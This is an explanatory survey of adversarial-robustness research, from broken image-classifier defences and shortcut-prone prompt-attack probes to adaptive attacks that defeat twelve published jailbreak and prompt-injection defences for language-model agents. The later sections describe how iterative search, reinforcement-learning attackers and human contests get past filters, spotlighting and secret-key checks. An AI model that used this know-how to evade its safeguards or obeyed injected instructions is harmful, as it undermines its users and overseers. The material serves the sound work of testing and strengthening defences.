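By 2018, developers of defences had begun testing against PGD and similar attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but had not proved it. Seven owed their scores to what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model still had errors within the attacker's reach but its gradient did not lead to them. Some defences included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, which changed the gradient each time, or ran so many calculations in a row that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues got around these problems, defeating six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

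Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 80%, and the new attack reduced it to 30%. The original paper already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because a transfer attack had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, had left it at 80%.

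The two defences that withstood attack both used adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack during training and teaches the model the correct labels for the attacked images. The stronger one had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. This was much lower than the accuracy claimed for thermometer encoding, but Athalye and colleagues could not show that the 47% figure was overstated.

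Two years later, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence was a detector reported to catch 71.4% of attacked images. It caught none once the attack was adapted, so attacked images were less likely to set it off than ordinary ones. Another defence used so much randomness that it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier mislabelled it.

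The table gives the robust accuracy of four defences, as their developers reported it and after an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the first three, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the fourth.

| Defence | What it does | Reported | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns pixel values into ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
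| Randomization layer | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |

### One defence in detail

Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to make gradients useless. Each layer passes on only its largest outputs (one in ten in the version Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, which makes the model's scores jump.

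The claimed 50.0% was for CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255. Xiao and colleagues had run gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, as well as transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so one could hardly have brought accuracy below the claimed 50%.

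The gradient attacks failed for a different reason. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found very short, almost flat stretches separated by jumps. A gradient computed on one of these stretches contains no information about the jumps.

An invented example with one pixel value shows how this can mislead an attacker who wants to lower the model's score for the correct label. As the pixel value goes from 0 to 1, the score falls from 10 to 0 in 100 evenly spaced jumps. It drops by 0.11 at each jump and rises by 0.01 between jumps. The gradient between jumps is +1, so a gradient attack wrongly lowers the pixel value. The scores at 0.3 and 0.4 are 7 and 6, so the slope over that larger distance is −10, and the attacker should raise the pixel value.

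Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, which found errors only by luck. They then replaced the model's own gradient with an estimate of the overall slope, calculated at each step from the model's outputs at 20,000 random points around the image. After 100 steps, the model's robust accuracy was 0.16%. For the version without adversarial training, it was 0%, compared with a claimed 13.1%.

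This attack runs the network about two million times for each image. Athalye and colleagues argue that the amount of computation an attack needs should not count in a defence's favour, because a model that takes ten times as long to attack has just as many errors as before.

The result is also far worse than the 47% that adversarial training had achieved alone. Adversarial training corrects only the errors that the training attack finds. k-Winners-Take-All hid errors from gradient attacks, and it probably hid them from the training attack too, so training did not correct them.

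### A procedure for adaptive evaluation

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing defences, based on the ways earlier tests had gone wrong. The tester first states the threat model precisely enough for someone else to disprove the claim of robustness. Instead of "robust to attacks", which is too vague to test, the tester might claim "90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 and the attacker knows everything about the model".

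The tester then attacks the whole system, including any detector or step that cleans up the image before classification, and adapts the attack's loss to that system. If the system rejects suspicious images, for instance, the loss has to reward images that are both misclassified and accepted. Existing attacks with their usual settings are only a starting point, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

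Next, the tester varies the limit on the size of the changes and plots the attack's success rate at each limit. With a large enough limit, every defence must fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by 0.5, the attacker can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can tell what it used to show. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had kept some of its accuracy at this limit in its developers' tests, so the attack used in those tests must have been failing.

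Other checks also look for results that a working attack could not produce:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should beat black-box attacks and random noise.
- Doubling the number of steps should not produce more errors. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

The tester should also count an image as robust only if none of the attacks on it fools the model. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, but only 10 of those images are the same. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can try both fools the model on 70 images, so the right figure is 30%.

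Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist to decide whether a defence works. A useless defence could meet every item, and adversarial training, which has held up against attacks, does not meet them all.

Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the final use of a test set. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the tester has to adapt the attack again. The comparison is imperfect because reusing an attack is much more dangerous than reusing a test set. Image researchers reused their test sets for a decade with little harm to the rankings, but a developer who adjusts a defence until a particular attack fails may only have hidden the errors from that attack, and the next attacker can use a different one.

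### Testing the attack

When an attack fails, even a careful tester may not know whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed running the attack on a problem where an error certainly exists. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer. For a given test image, they generate random variations, some well inside the attacker's limit and some at its edge. They train the new layer to give the inner images one label and the edge images another. The original image belongs with the inner images, so every edge image is a known error within the attacker's limit.

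The developer's attack must now find such an error, and it passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of test images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random guessing with about the same number of attempts. If guessing does nearly as well, the test is too easy to show anything.

A defence by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, and nobody had yet broken it. Its developers' attack found planted errors for only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that the model kept changing during the attack because it was still updating some of its internal averages. They fixed this and increased the attack's steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found a planted error every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

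The test missed mistakes in two of the thirteen original evaluations, all of which were flawed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the model had given instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's errors. The test could not reveal this because the modified network labels every unattacked image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

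An attack can also break a defence while failing the test, as four of the improved attacks did. A defence by Mustafa and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under a self-tuning version of PGD, and 0.71% under a third attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, only the third attack still found the planted errors.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

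RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests most new defences of this kind with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the newest from 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% for ten of them and calls the best one the state of the art.

Adversarial training scored 47% in 2018, so a robust accuracy of 70.69% is real progress. But the best ordinary models label more than 98% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a model built to resist attack still gets about three in ten wrong under attack. Its true robust accuracy may be even lower, since AutoAttack is not designed for any particular defence. Certified methods such as randomized smoothing avoid this uncertainty, but in 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues judged that they still provided less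 robustness than adversarial training.

Choosing attacks for a standard set is also hard. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that developers compare new attacks with older ones under different settings and with different amounts of computation, which can make the new attacks look better than they are.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could devise these attacks. They gathered 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and was counted as breaking a defence if it reduced accuracy to less than half its level without an attack.

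In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but 13% and 30% of the real defences.

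In the earlier version of the paper, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. When the gradients existed but didn't help the attack, as with k-Winners-Take-All, the agent never found the remedy. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

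Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents had invented attack algorithms for language models that beat all earlier automated ones, and argued that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of attack.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that hardly any real attackers are limited to tiny changes in pixel values. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues agree that this threat model is "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

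That follows if the realistic attacker can also make the tiny changes, because extra options can only raise the worst-case risk. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel exactly. But when a pirate re-films a television screen, the camera alters all the pixel values, so a weakness to tiny changes may not matter. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because robustness to tiny changes, even when certified, doesn't guarantee robustness to cropping or rotation. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021), one of the leading attackers, came to a similar view, concluding that researchers had become very good at fooling models and should now attack real systems under realistic threat models.

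A second objection is that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tactics, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). Three of the six authors worked at Meta or Norton, whose products face such attacks every day. Their evidence includes 100 phishing webpages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors.

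*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Attackers have no access to the model's gradients, and outsiders are not supposed to be able to query it. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to hide a real intrusion. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

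This evidence gives good reason to doubt that attackers use PGD, but they can adapt without it. Spammers learned which words got their mail delivered, and the con artist in Kenya learned what a lender rewarded. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All did not follow the model's gradient either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one, presumably with more attempts. Gradients mainly help a tester quickly find errors that a patient attacker could find without them. They work especially well on images. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple programs break image defences far more effectively than people can, but skilled people still routinely beat programs at attacking language models.

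The usual reply to both objections is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except a secret key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to classifiers by requiring that anything the defender keeps secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to work out from the system's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image meet both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

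The principle is sound advice for designing a defence, but it does not predict how often attackers will succeed. A white-box robust accuracy of 0.16% means that for nearly every image, some small change makes the classifier get it wrong. How many people will find such changes depends on what they can see of the classifier, how often they can try and what they stand to gain. An intrusion detector that no outsider can query may never face an attacker who can find them. Carlini and colleagues accept that where attacks are rare and errors do little harm, robustness may not be worth even a small loss of clean accuracy. The operator of a copyright filter that anyone can test from a free account has much less reason to assume that attackers won't learn how to evade it.

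## Malicious-prompt classifiers: leaving out a whole dataset

One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated relied on the blank borders of MNIST digits, a peculiarity of that dataset. Detectors of forged speech have similarly relied on silence.

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, the most established collection for training and testing detectors of forged speech. Its genuine recordings start and end with longer silences than many of its forgeries, because developers usually design speech synthesisers to leave no silence at either end. The researchers trained a small neural network on only the length of each recording's opening silence, and it classified up to 85% of recordings correctly. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This means that at some threshold it missed 15.1% of forgeries and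 wrongly flagged the same share of genuine recordings.

Detectors that receive the whole recording also depended heavily on silence. One detector's equal error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed the silence from both ends of the test recordings. When they trimmed the training recordings of RawNet2, an established detector, its equal error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

Trimming may also remove legitimate evidence. Silence in real recordings contains faint background noise that a synthesiser may fail to imitate, and Müller and colleagues consider it acceptable for a detector to use that noise. The length of the silence only reflects how people built the dataset, and a forger could change it by adding a second of quiet.

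The official test set is stricter than a random split. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, note that its speakers are all new and that 11 of its 13 forgery methods do not appear in the training data. But it didn't expose this shortcut, because the genuine recordings have long silences in both the training and test sets. Elabid and Arar trained a classifier on each of the 12 layers of a newer speech model. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised every classifier's equal error rate, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points.

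### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Classifiers that screen prompts, the text given to a language model, can have the same problem. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, often through role play. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read while working for someone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email, may therefore carry out the attacker's instructions.

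Some detectors take the text of a prompt as input. Others, called activation probes, are small classifiers that take some of the numbers the language model computes internally. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of these numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Kramár, Engels and colleagues, who helped Google put probes into use, write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

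In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well such probes work on prompts from an unfamiliar source. The main probe was a logistic regression on 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. Fomin took the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model replied.

### Three tests of the same probe

Fomin gathered 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones included Enron emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one for testing, which left 17.

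Five-fold cross-validation tests a probe on each random fifth of the prompts after training it on the rest. Fomin also used the official held-out test sets for six of the datasets. In both tests, the probe was trained on other prompts from the same datasets.

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe trains on every dataset except one and is then tested on that one. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

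LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on everything except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The tester repeats this for every i, so 17 datasets require 17 rounds of training. Researchers who study distribution shift already used this kind of test, but Fomin found that developers of prompt-attack classifiers had not adopted it.

| Test on Llama-3.1-8B | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
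| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official held-out test sets | 0.997 |
| Whole dataset left out | 0.912 |

In cross-validation, the probe ranked 0.4% of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order. When whole datasets were left out of training, it misranked 8.8%.

ROC AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with only malicious or only harmless prompts, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds. Each round trained a new probe, so some of the drop may come from some probes giving higher scores overall than others. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A developer would have the same problem after deployment, because nobody can choose the best threshold for a source that has not yet appeared.

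The other three models had similar or larger drops. Between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing, ROC AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The cross-validation scores gave almost no reason to prefer one model to another. Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out accuracy to choose which layer to read in each of these three models, so even the lower figures may be slightly too high.

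The next table gives the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B for the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Official test set | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | All malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | All harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
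| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so part of each gap may exist because one sample was harder than the other. Mosscap's official test set has 27,728 prompts, for example, while the leave-one-dataset-out test used 10,114 different ones. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

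The large gaps would matter in use. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when Enron was among the training datasets and 17.4%, about one in six, when it was left out.

Detection rates varied widely across datasets without official test sets. The probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench's harmful requests when HarmBench was left out of training, and 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections when InjecAgent was left out. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent injections, so a good result on one model does not necessarily carry over to another.

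### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises an Enron email can label it "harmless" without checking for an attack.

A program could score each prompt by recognising which dataset it came from and using the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. The dataset sizes and class shares that Fomin lists imply that this program would reach an ROC AUC of about 0.97 without using any information about what an attack looks like. The real probe achieved 0.912 on datasets it was not trained on. Its cross-validation score of 0.996 is higher than 0.97, so it must also have learned to separate malicious from harmless prompts within some of the mixed datasets.

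The datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained another classifier on the model's activations to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it did so with up to 96.6% accuracy. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

Image researchers have known about this problem since 2011, when Torralba and Efros introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with three huge, varied collections of internet images. A neural network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When Liu and He instead drew the "datasets" at random from a single collection, the network could only try to memorise which dataset each image belonged to.

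Fomin looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role play. A probe trained on these features gives each a weight. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

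rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all i.

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when the dataset whose removal lowers it most is left out, its retention is 0.2. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

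Low retention also does not prove that a feature is useless elsewhere. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which contains nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly recognised such attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, and so would a feature that merely recognised Mosscap's standard opening message.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes respond to. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and the probe classified over 98% of held-out prompts correctly. Probes trained this way caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two malicious datasets they had not seen. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the held-out prompts.

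Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless but keep the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After the language model also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the requests in the malicious datasets.

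Training on a single malicious dataset makes such shortcuts especially likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 29.0% and 7.5% of HarmBench prompts, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8%. The studies also built their probes differently, so the variety of the training data may not explain the whole difference.

### Why removing the shortcuts did not help

If a few shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should improve results on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts found on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average ROC AUC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently supplied the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

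On five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, the average gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing was still 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, so single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap. These five exclude BIPIA, a collection of injections that is 95% malicious. A classifier cannot infer a prompt's label just by recognising which of these datasets it came from, but a mixed dataset can have shortcuts of its own, for example if its compilers wrote all the malicious prompts from a few templates.

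Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. Some gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the types of attack. Another trained a network to classify prompts while making it hard to tell which dataset each prompt came from. None changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result by more than two points. The best, which removed the 22 shortcuts on Gemma-3-27B, raised it by 0.7 points.

In the remedy that did worst, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets and removed them before training the probe. The overall result fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, rose by 21.4 points, but accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference to the overall result. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer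 cannot simply remove the first without losing some of the second.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average ROC AUC on datasets left out of training by up to about 4 points, though they do not claim to have closed the gap. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign".

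### When the test is too harsh or too lenient

Leaving out a dataset can make a classifier look worse than it will be in use, because the developer normally trains the final version on all the data. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured this effect with 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside to represent a new hospital and used the other four to predict how well a classifier would do there. They repeated this for each source and for four kinds of classifier.

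Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the ROC AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the kind of classifier. When one source was left out at a time, the average estimate was never more than 0.03 too low and was usually much closer. Individual estimates varied more. For one kind of classifier, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single result is not very reliable for a developer with only a few sources.

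The test is harsher when the omitted dataset is the only one of its kind. Without Mosscap, the probe had no training examples of password extraction, and it caught 79.4% of the attempts. A developer who expects such attempts would include Mosscap in the training data, and the probe would probably catch more. The Enron result may likewise understate how well the probe would work for a company that can train on its own email.

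The test is too lenient when the remaining datasets closely resemble the one left out. HarmBench and AdvBench both consist of direct harmful requests. Accuracy on the two together was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time, but 44.6% with both left out. About 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, also appeared in another dataset, so the probe was tested on some prompts it had already seen. The test also ignores dates, so it allows the same temporal bias as random splits of malware.

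A test can be too easy even when its attacks are new, if their formatting resembles that of the training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 publicly released text-based detectors, each set to a false positive rate of 1%. PIGuard, which had trained on inputs from BIPIA, caught 95.1% of BIPIA injections whose attack text was absent from its training data. It caught only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2%. Liu found no AgentDojo attacks in the training data that could be checked, but the detector's developers had trained it on similar documents and tool outputs with planted instructions.

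A developer should therefore leave out a dataset that differs from the training data about as much as real traffic will. Fomin suggests choosing datasets with varied attacks and formats, and checking how distinct they are with a classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from. If the classifier cannot tell two datasets apart, training on one and testing on the other is a weak test.

Leaving out a whole dataset does not measure security against an attacker who adapts, as Fomin states. The attacks in these datasets are fixed, even those in LLMail, which contestants had adapted to other defences. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on data chosen to differ from the training data and found designs that worked better on long prompts, but these improvements did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

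The gap for SafeGuard was only 1.2 points, but the probe still misclassified 3.3% of that dataset's prompts, so an attacker who keeps trying may get a malicious prompt past it.

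## Twelve language-model defences: fixed attacks against adaptive ones

Fomin tested probes on fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and built new attacks for each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two members of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken image defences in the same way.

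### Four kinds of defence

Three of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, such as an email, and tells the model how to treat it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned to prevent jailbreaks.

Another three train the model itself on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection.

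Four of the twelve defences are filters, which are separate classifiers that read the incoming text and block whatever they flag. The filters are Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the incoming text with an instruction to ignore that text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call presumably came from the text it read and not from the user.

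### How the attacks adapt

Every attack in the study repeats four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method of proposing, using what the scores revealed.

Text is harder than images to attack by following a gradient, because changing a single word can abruptly alter a model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used one only against RPO. They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write higher-scoring attacks against RPO and four other defences. Against the remaining seven, and also against MetaSecAlign, they used a search in which one language model revised earlier attempts and another rated how close each had come to succeeding.

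They ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario but seldom needed that many. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

### The scores before and after

The table gives the team's own measurements. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column shows the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

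| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
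| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer using that model could not have learned anything about the defences from that attack. The adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%.

The paper's most striking figures for Spotlighting are attack success rates of 1% for the fixed attack and 99% for the adaptive one. Spotlighting explains little of the low fixed-attack rate, because the team measured it on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

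MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

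Keeping MELON's workings secret reduced the search's success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 95%, when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, to 76%.

### Why training on known attacks did not generalise

A language model trained on a list of injections may learn only the style of that list, like a spam filter retrained on last week's spam. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training examples, which developers typically write from a handful of templates. The model learns to ignore text that resembles the templates, but it isn't trained to check whether the user wanted the requested action, so an attacker can ask for the same action in different words.

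Having a program generate more attack examples may not help, because a program rewarded for each success tends to find one approach that works and repeat it. Thousands of examples may therefore cover only a few approaches. Adversarial training of image classifiers worked better because the developer ran a new attack on the current model throughout training. Nasr and colleagues add that even this protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

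### Why filters raise false alarms

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack better than any other filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes. Real notes also ask people to send files or change appointments, so a filter that reads only the text can't easily tell the two apart. If its developer lowers the threshold to catch these injections, the filter will also block legitimate requests. Whether a request is an attack often depends on who sent it and what the user asked for, and the text may not show either.

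Jailbreak detectors also tend to flag harmless questions on alarming subjects, such as a shopkeeper asking how shoplifters operate. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for several detectors. SelfDefend wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary prompts but 55% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Adding such prompts, labelled as harmless, to its training data reduced the 55% to 26%. For most of the other detectors, the same remedy also reduced the share of jailbreaks they caught.

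### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, participants tried to trick an agent into taking a particular action by writing text that it would read during an AgentDojo task. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Together, the participants beat all 40 challenges.

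Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated search. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many participants tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

By late 2026 the advantage may have shifted to automated attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Teams of AI agents that shared notes on what had worked found successful injections against even the most robust models tested, and more capable agents succeeded more often.

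The contest figure comes from transferring attacks that people wrote against other models, so it does not show that people would fail if they attacked the new models directly. The agents also had an easier goal in one respect, because they only had to make the model take an unrelated action. That action could be harmless, so a model's knowledge of what is dangerous protected it less. For the Gemini models, the researchers also switched off the protections that run outside the model.

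### Checking the grader

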